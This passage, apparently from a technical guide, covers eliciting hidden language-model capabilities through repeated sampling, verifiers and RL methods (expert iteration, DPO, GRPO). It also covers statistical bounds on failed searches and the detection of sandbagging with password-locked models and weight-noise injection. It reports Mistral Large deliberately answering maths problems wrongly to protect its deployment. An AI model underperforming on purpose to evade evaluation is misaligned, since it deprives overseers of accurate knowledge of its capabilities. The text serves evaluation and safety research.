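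Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Each program the language model writes is usually a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One call to the model can therefore lead to a low-compute search through millions of candidates. On one easy problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, but the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

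The evolutionary method may add less than these results suggest. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared a similar open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully and asked for new ones, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the result on any single problem could be luck.

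Human choices often mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all of them reached 0.3482 on the same budget. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months reformulating problems before AlphaEvolve found valid solutions. If an evaluator supplies this kind of help, the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do for someone without the expertise.

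Tree search works on unfinished solutions. The model proposes several next steps, the search extends the most promising ones, and it returns to an earlier step when a branch fails. This suits proofs and long computer tasks, provided the evaluator can score partial progress. Independent sampling is still the sensible first choice for an evaluator, since it doesn't require scoring partial progress and it estimates p directly.

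### Three claims about the model's ability

A successful search can support three different claims. The table illustrates them with Chen and colleagues' results for Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, on 164 short programming problems.

| Claim | What to measure | Codex-S |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce a right answer | pass@k, using the tester's verifier | 77.5% of problems within 100 attempts |
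| The model with a verifier attached can deliver one | Share of problems for which the selected answer is right | 77.5% if the user has the unit tests; 44.5% if selection relies on the model's own probabilities |
| The model alone can deliver one reliably | Success rate of a single attempt on each problem | 37.7% on average |

For a user with a verifier, the second claim matters most. Someone trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether an attack worked, so a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts may be useful to them. The number of checks may still be limited, for example if failed attacks alert the defenders. A user asking for medical advice usually can't check the answer quickly, so the third claim matters for them. An evaluator can conclude from the first claim alone that there is an ability to elicit, but not that any user could benefit from it.

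Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 mathematics problems and checked them against the answer key. At least one answer was correct for 98.4% of the problems. When they selected answers without the key, by majority vote or with a learned reward model, the best result was 41.4%. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 improved that result by less than a percentage point. A majority vote cannot find a rare correct answer, because the most common answer is still wrong.

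Without a perfect verifier, the gain from repeated sampling depends on how the user chooses among the attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), choosing the best of eight attempts raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2% with one learned verifier, but only to about 59.5% with two others. In *CWM* (2025), a coding model's score rose from 53.9% to 65.8% when it wrote its own tests to choose among its attempts, and to 58.4% with a majority vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that imperfect verifiers work almost as well as perfect ones for small samples, but that their performance levels off for large ones because wrong answers accumulate among those they accept.

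If the verifier is a capable model, part of the combined result may come from its abilities rather than those of the model under test. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found a case in video question answering where the verifier did better by answering the questions itself than by choosing among another model's answers. An evaluator should measure the verifier's score on the task before attributing the combined result to the model under test.

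### When to move from sampling to training

The decision depends on how many correct answers the first round of training would contain. Let p be the average success rate on the training tasks with the best prompt found so far, and m the number of rollouts in one round. The expected number of successes is pm. If pm is 10, the chance of a round with no successes is below one in 10,000. If pm is 1, the chance is about 37%. A reasonable rule of thumb is:

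- **pm of 10 or more:** start training, provided that the successes come from several different problems.
- **pm between 1 and 10:** use larger rounds or improve the prompt first.
- **pm below 1:** keep searching with fixed weights, or add easier tasks or partial credit.

With the 640 answers per round that Greenblatt and colleagues used, a success rate of 2% would be enough to get the ten correct answers needed to start. At 0.1%, a round of that size would probably include no correct answers, and the evaluator would need about 10,000 answers per round. The ten should not include answers to problems that the model already solves half the time, or answers that a second verifier rejects.

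The evaluator also has to compare how many rollouts training and further sampling would take. Finding one correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, so finding one for each of N problems takes about N/p if their success rates are similar. Training that takes T rollouts can save effort only when N/p is greater than T. At a success rate of 0.1%, finding answers to 24 problems by sampling takes about as many rollouts as a 24,000-rollout training run. With fewer problems and a good verifier, sampling takes fewer rollouts even if training would work perfectly. But to find out whether the model alone could become reliable, the evaluator should train as soon as pm is high enough, because drawing more samples does not improve a single attempt.

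## Training the model on answers the verifier accepts

Once a search with fixed weights has found some correct answers, an evaluator can train the model to give correct answers more often. Several procedures can do this, and they differ in how much they use the wrong answers and in the access they need.

### Three training procedures

*Expert iteration* fine-tunes the model on its best-scoring answers, breaking ties at random, and then collects new answers from the updated model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this needs only fine-tuning access, so an outside evaluator could do it through a developer's fine-tuning service without having the weights.

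*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same problem, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. The iterated version has four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each problem.
2. The verifier scores them, and the evaluator discards pairs with equal scores.
3. The evaluator saves a copy of the current model as a reference and trains the model to minimise

   −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

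4. The trained model becomes the new reference and writes the next pairs.

π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Plain DPO skips the fourth step and takes every pair from the original model, so it is not online.

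*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) compares larger sets of answers:

1. The current model writes a group of G answers to each problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward R_i.
3. The procedure calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of its group:

   A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It limits how far one round can move the probability of each token, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.
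5. The updated model writes the next groups.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If seven are correct, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38. The rarer result therefore has the larger effect per answer.

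The table compares what each procedure can learn from 640 answers when the model is right 1% of the time.

| Procedure | Expected useful material in 640 answers | If every answer is wrong | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, keeping 64 | 6.4 right answers, mixed with about 58 wrong ones | Trains on 64 random wrong answers | Fine-tuning service |
| Iterated DPO | 6.3 pairs with one right and one wrong answer | No pairs to train on | Weights, or a service that offers DPO |
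| GRPO, groups of 8 | 6.2 groups with both right and wrong answers | No signal from the reward | Usually the weights |

All three procedures have almost the same amount of useful training material, because even the more sophisticated ones depend on the few correct answers that the model happens to produce.

### Why identical scores give no gradient

The gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights. In GRPO, each answer's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by that answer's advantage. If every answer in a group gets the same score, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the weights. This happens whenever every answer in the group fails a pass-or-fail verifier, even if some are near misses and others are refusals, because the verifier gives them all the same score.

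The pass@k formula, with k equal to the group size, gives the chance that a group contains at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, this chance is 7.7% for a group of 8 and 47% for a group of 64. More than nine in ten groups of 8 therefore take compute to generate but produce no gradient. The waste shrinks as the model improves, and at a success rate of 5%, about a third of groups of 8 contain a success. It grows again when the model is nearly perfect, because groups that are entirely correct produce no gradient either. These make up 92% of groups of 8 at a success rate of 99%.

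Larger groups don't increase the expected number of successes from a fixed number of rollouts. With 640 rollouts and an average success rate of 1%, an evaluator should expect 6.4 successes whether they sample 8 answers to each of 80 problems or 64 answers to each of 10. Smaller groups spread the successes over more problems, while larger groups give a better estimate of each problem's difficulty and a better chance of at least one success on a very hard problem.

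DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical scores and samples more until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative, but the evaluator still has to generate the discarded answers. At a success rate of 1% and a group size of 16, about 15% of groups are usable, so the evaluator must generate about 108 answers for each usable group.

### How far a KL penalty lets the probability move

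Many RL methods maximise the reward while penalising distance from the original model. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the trained model's, the objective is to maximise

E_q[R(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over the trained model's answers. The optimum has an exact form, which Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use to analyse what training does to rare answers:

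q*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q equals q*, so q* is the optimum.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the odds of a right answer are multiplied by exp(1/β). If the original model is right with probability s, the optimum is right with probability

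s·exp(1/β) / [s·exp(1/β) + 1 − s]

At β = 0.2, the odds are multiplied by 148, so a starting probability of 1% becomes about 60%, but one in a million becomes about 0.015%.

| β | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.01% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

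A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by the penalty strength β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times more likely the common answer was at the start. Small changes in β can therefore decide whether a rare ability becomes visible, and Li and Liu observe that this can make a behaviour appear suddenly. A low score after training with a strong penalty may only mean that the penalty kept the model from changing much.

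The table describes the ideal optimum. The formula applies to every possible answer, including those that the model never produces, but a real run can only reinforce an answer after sampling it. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, a run of 32,000 rollouts has a 3% chance of containing a success, and if it contains none, lowering β will not help.

GRPO doesn't have quite the same optimum, because it divides the reward by the group's standard deviation. This widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 2 when the success rate is 50%, and to about 10 when it is 1%. A given β therefore holds back a rare success less than the table suggests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the optimum for each round of GRPO from the reference model, the previous round's model and that model's success rate. It proves that the success rate ends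 up higher than the reference model's and, under mild assumptions, converges to a fixed value. Like the table, these results describe ideal updates and don't guarantee that a finite run will find a rare answer.

### The experiments on password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested RL on hidden abilities of known size, using three tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | What counted as correct |
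|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 that GPT-4 could solve, converted to C++ | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The output matches the reference |
| Explaining faults in programs | 3,726 programs that GPT-4 had deliberately broken | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The explanation is close to GPT-4's own |
| Mathematics | 12,500 from the MATH dataset | Deepseek-7B-Math | The answer is right |

The check on the second task is the weakest. It converts both explanations into vectors and accepts the pair if their similarity is above 0.8. The researchers chose this threshold by hand-labelling 50 explanations, and they describe the method as imperfect.

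Each set of problems was divided into four parts: 10% for training the weak model, 40% for locking the strong one, 30% for elicitation and 20% for measuring the result. Every final score is the share of problems the model solved with its most likely answer, averaged over three runs.

For each task, the researchers varied whether the locked model, without the password, imitated Pythia-7B, Pythia-1B, Pythia-400M or a source of random text. They had first fine-tuned the Pythia models on good answers, because otherwise these models often made no meaningful attempt. This fine-tuning represents an evaluator who can at least show the model what an attempt looks like.

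They then applied four methods without the password, all with a reward of 1 or 0:

- **Expert iteration** ran for 50 rounds of 640 answers, keeping the best 64 each time, or 32,000 answers in all.
- **Filtering** used the same numbers, but every answer came from the separate weak model.
- **Iterated DPO** ran for 12 rounds, with two answers to each of 1,100 problems per round, or 26,400 in all.
- **Plain DPO** used as many answers, all from the original locked model.

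For programs and explanations, expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the gap between the locked score and the score with the password, if the weak behaviour was good enough. The paper plots this recovery but doesn't print the values, so it doesn't support an exact percentage. It also doesn't claim this for filtering or plain DPO, in which the improving model doesn't supply new answers.

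Whether RL worked depended largely on the quality of the weak behaviour. Worse starting points slowed learning and sometimes prevented it. Pythia-1B was so poor at MATH that a model imitating it failed to find good solutions, and RL from this start did worse on MATH than on the other tasks. The locked model's score with the password showed that it had the mathematical ability throughout.

The random-text models were a control in which RL had no good behaviour to reinforce. The researchers drew a random score for every token, converted the scores into fixed probabilities and trained the model to generate text with those probabilities when the password was absent. As expected, RL could not find good behaviour from this start. The researchers had also tried giving every token the same probability, but this did not lock the model well. If a slight preference for the right token remains, a model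 that always picks its most likely token will answer correctly, even though its random samples are nonsense. An evaluator should therefore try the model's most likely answer as well as random samples before concluding that it never succeeds.

Training may have weakened the lock regardless of the reward. On two of the four tasks in the wider study, fine-tuning on a few more of the weak model's answers slightly raised the score. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the RL results, because models also learned quickly under RL in settings without the effect. However, one of the random-text models scored above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suggested that a related effect might be the cause.

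The results also held without a literal password. In another experiment, the model answered mathematics problems well when they were in English with LaTeX formulas, and badly when they were in Spanish with plain-text formulas. RL on the Spanish problems worked about as well as it had with a password, and it also worked when the researchers reversed the two formats. This setup looks more like an ordinary elicitation failure than the password does, because the model has learned to do a task in one format but not another.

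The researchers also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL method, but found it hard to get working. PPO normally trains an extra network to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. The paper doesn't explain why PPO was difficult, so this is not evidence that PPO can't elicit hidden abilities, but it does show how an evaluator might get a low score because of the training set-up. DPO's results depended on the learning rate (the size of each update), and the researchers chose the best of three values.

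Each RL run took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor, so compute was not the main obstacle for models of this size. More recently, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the base for all its sandbagging models. It reports positive results from using training to elicit hidden capabilities in password-locked models, on benchmarks with clear right answers.

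### Finding the first successes

If sampling produces too few successes for RL, fine-tuning the model on a few demonstrations first can help. Greenblatt and colleagues took a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B and fine-tuned it on 16 answers from a somewhat better model, either Pythia-7B or Stable Zephyr 2B. RL then often reached a high score in fewer steps. They compared 8 and 64 passes through the 16 answers, and concluded that this fine-tuning should stop earlier than the validation score suggests. This may be because a model that has copied the 16 answers too closely produces less varied attempts, which gives RL fewer distinct answers to reinforce.

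Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also recommends supervised fine-tuning first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero. The advice comes from one practitioner's experiments on one or a few graphics processors, not a controlled comparison. Before changing the training, Verma advises checking whether scores vary within groups and whether the program that extracts the final answer works, because a broken extractor can give every answer a zero and training won't fix it.

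Starting with easier tasks is another way to get a signal. Suppose a model solves 20% of easy problems and 0.1% of hard ones. A group of 8 attempts contains at least one success 83% of the time on an easy problem but only 0.8% of the time on a hard one, so almost all early learning will come from the easy problems. This helps if the improvement carries over to the hard ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it did for supervised fine-tuning on MATH, where demonstrations from one difficulty level unlocked the others, but they didn't run the same test with RL. An evaluator who begins with easy tasks should keep some hard ones in the mix and track the success rate on those separately.

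Partial credit can also serve as a training signal, but it helped only a little in the 2024 experiments. For programs, the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail reward with GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating of the solution from 1 to 5. For explanations, they rewarded the similarity score itself instead of whether it passed a threshold. Both changes made learning slightly faster but didn't change the overall results. Performance on programs eventually fell because the highest-rated code was not always correct.

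GRPO can make this problem worse. Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong, but one earns 0.01 for good formatting. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Even a tiny bonus can therefore dominate training while real successes are rare. It is safer to give partial credit only for steps that a correct solution needs, and to remove it once complete successes appear regularly.

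A successful earlier run can also help. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) first trained a model with RL, then restarted from the same base model. In each group of 16 answers, the new model wrote 15 alone. As it wrote the other, the procedure replaced tokens that were much less likely under the earlier RL-trained model. It used this answer for training only if it was correct, and stopped the assistance after 60 steps. On two Qwen models, this took fewer steps than DAPO and gave better results. The method could speed up an evaluator's second run on related tasks, but it can't help a first search that has found nothing, because it needs an RL-trained model.

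### Group size, temperature and the strength of the penalty

A group size of 16 is reasonable to start with when the success rate is a few per cent. At a 5% success rate, 56% of groups contain a success. At 0.1%, only 1.6% do, and an evaluator would do better to improve the model's starting point than to use enormous groups. The similar setting in expert iteration is the number of answers kept in each round. Greenblatt and colleagues compared 16, 64 and 256 with the same total compute, and 64 worked best. Smaller rounds update the model more often, but each contains fewer successes.

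The sampling temperature has to be high enough for the answers in a group to differ. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely, including the one that starts a correct solution and those that ruin it. Suppose a solution depends on one choice that the model gets right 1% of the time, followed by 300 routine tokens, each of which it gets right 99.9% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model succeeds in 0.74% of attempts. At 1.1, this rises to 0.86%. At 1.5, the correct first choice is more than four times as likely as at 1, but errors in the routine tokens reduce the success rate to 0.23%. The evaluator should therefore measure the success rate at several temperatures before training and choose the one that produces successes on the most problems.

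Training tends to make a model's answers less varied even if the temperature stays the same. Verma describes a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how varied its choices were, collapsed at step 30. If this happens before the model has found the hidden behaviour, later rounds will mostly repeat the same failures.

The loss of variety can also affect correct answers. At the ideal optimum above, two correct answers keep their relative probabilities because both are multiplied by the same factor. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO in practice favours correct answers that are already more likely. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network for 200 steps. On easy problems, the chance of at least one success rose for every number of attempts from 1 to 32, but on hard problems it fell for 32 attempts. An extra reward for correct answers to which the model gave low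 probability removed this bias and greatly improved the 32-attempt result. The toy network is far simpler than a language model, but the researchers had seen the same decline in their main experiments. An evaluator looking for a rare ability should record success over many attempts as well as single-attempt accuracy, because single-attempt accuracy can improve while rare solutions disappear.

The limit on each token's change also means that rare tokens gain probability slowly. In its standard form, GRPO stops rewarding an increase once a token is 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore gain only about 0.2 percentage points in a round, while one at 50% can gain 10. DAPO raises the limit on increases, to 28% in the Qwen experiments, and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%, so rare tokens can gain slightly more per round.

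DAPO also removes the KL penalty. A weak penalty or none makes sense for an evaluator who wants the highest score, because a strong one can hide an ability that the run has already found. However, the model can then move further from its starting point, which makes it harder to argue that it had the ability before training. A compromise is to start with a moderate penalty and lower it if the model sometimes succeeds but its success rate has stopped rising.

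Resetting the reference model, as iterated DPO does after every round, also weakens the penalty, even if β stays the same. With β = 0.2, three rounds that each reached the ideal optimum would raise a starting probability of one in a million to 0.015%, then 2.2%, then 77%. The evaluator should report how often the reference was reset, because β alone does not determine how far the model could move.

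### When to stop

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The evaluator should instead test saved versions of the model on the selection tasks at regular intervals, and stop training when several tests in a row show no improvement. The best version may be one saved well before the end.

These tests need enough tasks to show a real difference. Verma found that the ranking of models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 independent tasks and about 2 points with 500. An evaluator using a small test could easily stop after an unlucky score.

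A score that has stopped rising is a reason to stop training only if the model was still able to learn. If the answers within most groups get the same score, or the answers have become nearly identical, the evaluator should first change the tasks or the sampling and continue from an earlier version of the model. It is best to set the total number of rollouts, the intervals between tests and the stopping rule in advance, because an evaluator may otherwise be tempted to stop early when a low score is convenient and to continue when it is not.

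## What can be concluded when the search finds nothing

A search that ends without an accepted answer has at least six possible explanations, only one of which is that the model lacks the ability. The table lists them roughly in the order an evaluator should check them, starting with the easiest.

| Explanation | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|
| The verifier rejects right answers | Known correct solutions, written in the model's usual format, fail the check |
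| Refusals, missing tools or length limits stop the model | Transcripts contain refusals, tool errors or answers that break off |
| The training settings are bad | The model scored higher before training, or the same settings fail on an easier task |
| Right answers are too rare to sample | The model solves easier versions, or can finish a solution that someone else has started |
| The model withholds the ability | Its score is out of line with its scores on related tasks |
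| The model lacks the ability | No direct sign; this is what remains when the other checks find nothing |

A transcript without refusals is weak evidence that a model is showing its full ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the testers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's evaluation scores improved, and on most tasks they got worse. Earlier studies had recovered hidden performance this way, often with training data much closer to the evaluation tasks.

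RL with bad settings can also destroy an ability the model started with. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, trained a model that operates simple web pages by clicking and typing. Before RL, it completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes. A learning rate of 0.000003 left the score about the same, 0.00001 cut it to 33.3%, and 0.00002 cut it to zero. An evaluator who tested only the model trained at the highest rate would find no sign of the original model's ability.

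A score curve can also stay flat above zero. None of Gan and colleagues' 18 runs reliably improved on the starting score. The two best gained 3.6 points, with an error range of zero to about ten points, so the test was too small to exclude a moderate gain. When scores plateau like this, Verma advises checking whether the model can reach the remaining solutions at all.

### What zero successes prove

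With a success rate of p per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is just under 0.1%. This means that if the success rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95% of such searches would have found a success. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model lacks the ability.

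The bound applies only to the model, the mix of prompts and problems, and the sampling procedure that produced the attempts, including the temperature, tools and length limit. It is also a bound on the average success rate across problems. If the evaluator made ten attempts at each of 300 problems, the average success rate is below 0.1%, but the rate on any particular problem could be as high as 26%, which matters if one success would be dangerous.

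Repeating the same prompt adds little evidence about other prompts. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 prompts 100 times each and none works. If the 30 were a random sample of reasonable prompts, up to 9.5% of all reasonable prompts could still work reliably (at 95% confidence). In practice the same few people wrote all 30, so the sample isn't random and the share could be higher.

The verifier's false negatives also loosen the upper bound on the model's success rate. If the verifier rejects 40% of right answers at random, the bound after 3,000 failed attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. If it rejects every right answer to a problem, for example because a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, the search gives no bound for that problem.

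The rollouts of a failed GRPO run can count towards the sample size n. Zero rewards leave the weights practically unchanged, so the rollouts come from much the same model. A run of 32,000 rollouts without a success puts the average success rate below about 0.01%. But such a run only samples the original model many times, so the evaluator learns nothing about what training could do.

### Why more training may still succeed

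In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that went from no successes to near-perfect performance. They asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs for a puzzle in a language they had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions before. It solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. By the formula above, its average success rate was probably below 0.02%.

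GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not raise the success rate. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed, but this reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, with complete solutions still below 1%. When they switched back to pass or fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. At their default of 768 rollouts per step, those 450 steps took about 346,000 rollouts, more than ten times the full expert-iteration budget in the password-locked experiments. An evaluator with an ordinary budget would have stopped long before the rise.

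Whether the search succeeds can also depend on the choice of training problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small Qwen model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one arm. The model never succeeded on networks with ten arms of ten nodes each, and it still earned no reward when trained with any of four RL methods, three of them meant to help when rewards are rare. When they drew half of the training problems from networks with five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large networks with ordinary RL. A model trained only on the smaller networks solved about 65% of the large ones.

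Training on other easy problems did not help. When the smaller networks had only two arms, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When the arms were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither method works on the large network, so failure after training on easier tasks is also weak evidence that the ability is out of reach.

Gan and colleagues propose a quick test before training that compares the success rate of random samples with that of the model's most likely answer. They argue that GRPO can improve the model only if the random samples succeed more often. This fits their own runs but does not hold as a general limit on RL. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the samples never succeeded, so they could not have outperformed the most likely answer, yet training still worked once it included partial credit. The test is more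 useful for predicting whether training with only pass-or-fail rewards will improve the model.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a run of the same pipeline on a case where the evaluator knows there is something to find. If the pipeline fails there, its failure on the real model is uninformative.

The simplest control is to run the same search on an easier task. Prakash and Buvanesh ran all four RL methods on networks with three arms of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. All four learned it, so their implementations worked. Gan and colleagues kept their reward and training recipe but chose tasks on which random samples beat the most likely answer, and the score rose by 22 points. These controls rule out a broken pipeline, but they don't test whether a working one can find an ability that almost never appears, because both began with plenty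 of successes to reinforce.

A password-locked model is a closer match to a model with a hidden ability. The evaluator takes a model that has the ability, locks it, and gives it to a team that doesn't know the password. The team then tries to recover the ability with the same verifier, budget and settings as in the real search. The locked model should also start at about the same success rate as the real target, since recovering an ability from 5% is no evidence that the pipeline could recover one from 0.01%.

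Such controls sometimes fail. When Greenblatt and colleagues used Pythia-1B as the weak model, RL failed on the mathematics task, and an evaluator without the password could easily have concluded that the password-locked model was bad at mathematics.

A few passes do not establish that a pipeline is reliable. A pipeline that recovers the ability in all three locked models could still miss up to 63% of similar cases, by the same formula as before. Getting this bound below 10% would take 29 passes without a failure, and even then it would apply only to cases that resemble the controls.

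Natural cases may also be harder, partly because locked models were trained directly on the strong behaviour and start from a weak imitation of it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model can rely on a simple rule about whether the password is present, while an ordinary model's failure may depend on its context in much more complicated ways.

Researchers tested part of this concern with very small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned the task before being locked, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still a small number. This suggests that locking a finished model makes the control somewhat too easy, but the experiment used demonstrations, not RL, to unlock the models.

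Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about intentional sandbagging, because good answers may be less prominent in a model that nobody has trained to give them. They also didn't model a developer who tries to make an ability hard to recover by fine-tuning.

### Deliberate withholding and weight noise

If a model consistently avoids good answers, RL may have nothing to reinforce. RL has failed to recover an ability from some models trained to underperform, including Greenblatt and colleagues' random-text models. The reward curve can be flat either because the model avoids good answers or because it cannot produce them, so the evaluator needs a check that does not depend on the model's attempts improving.

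One such check adds random noise to the model's weights. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should make a model that is performing normally worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. They tested each model at about 100 noise levels, repeated this with five random draws, and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models performing normally and 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones.

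In one case, the model was not told to underperform. Mistral Large read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test. It then got 66.6% of 30 problems right, while two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports much weaker results on password-locked models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but results usually improved somewhat in both cases, so the researchers could not use an improvement to tell sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. Taking the best of several hundred noisy scores will produce some improvement by luck alone.

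If the search finds no successes, the original score is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The evaluator can instead count correct answers from the noisy models and compare them with the same number of fresh attempts by the original. Repeated, verified successes would be good evidence of a hidden ability, since random noise is very unlikely to give a model the ability to do a difficult task. They would not show why the model had failed before. A lack of improvement would be only weak evidence that the ability is absent, because noise can damage the ability as easily as it can damage whatever suppresses it. Tice and colleagues expect this problem to be worse on harder tasks such as software engineering, which they did not test.

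### When a failed search bounds risk

A search gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs an upper bound on the harm it could do. Redwood Research sets out the extra assumptions an upper bound requires and distinguishes two kinds. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could achieve with the model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. *Generalisation-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become if something in real use unlocked an ability it had not shown in testing.

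For the human bound, a test team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are more numerous and probably more skilled, and both groups can read the same published research. If the contractors fail, the terrorists will probably fail too.

This comparison of skill and labour leaves out the number of attempts. Suppose the true success rate is 0.01%. A team that makes 3,000 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success, while users who make a million attempts between them will get about 100 successes. Users who can check their results will know which attempts worked. The team therefore needs to make more attempts, or find a much better prompt, before it can use its failure to put an upper bound on what a large number of users could do.

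The human bound also goes out of date as methods improve. A developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the search when someone publishes a better training method, and restrict access if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access, and no test team can stand in for every researcher who might later work on the model.

The generalisation bound is harder to establish. One way is to argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging because it cannot work out how, because its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or because it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research judged that models could barely reason about how to sandbag. The Mistral Large case weakens the first argument, since the model wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to avoid jeopardising its deployment. A normal-looking pattern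 of scores is also weak evidence if a model imitates a less capable one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, testers who could not train the models had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers among five models, and classified only one of the five correctly.

The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task and argue that this would have removed any sandbagging. That argument depends on three claims:

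- If the model sandbags on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
- Sandbagging lowers its training score.
- Training removes behaviour that lowers the score.

The first claim can fail if a model underperforms on very few tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing, and a model that sandbags only on the task of colluding with other models. If that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on it. One of the models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* underperformed only on hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

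If every rollout scores zero, the evaluator can't argue that RL would have exposed a hidden ability. Sandbagging scores no worse than the model's other attempts, so training doesn't discourage it. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose specific strategies, check whether the model carries them out competently, and write replacement actions for training if it does suspiciously badly. This could restore a useful signal, but only if people can think of a strategy that would work and recognise a poor attempt at it.

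## Checking whether a higher score shows the intended ability

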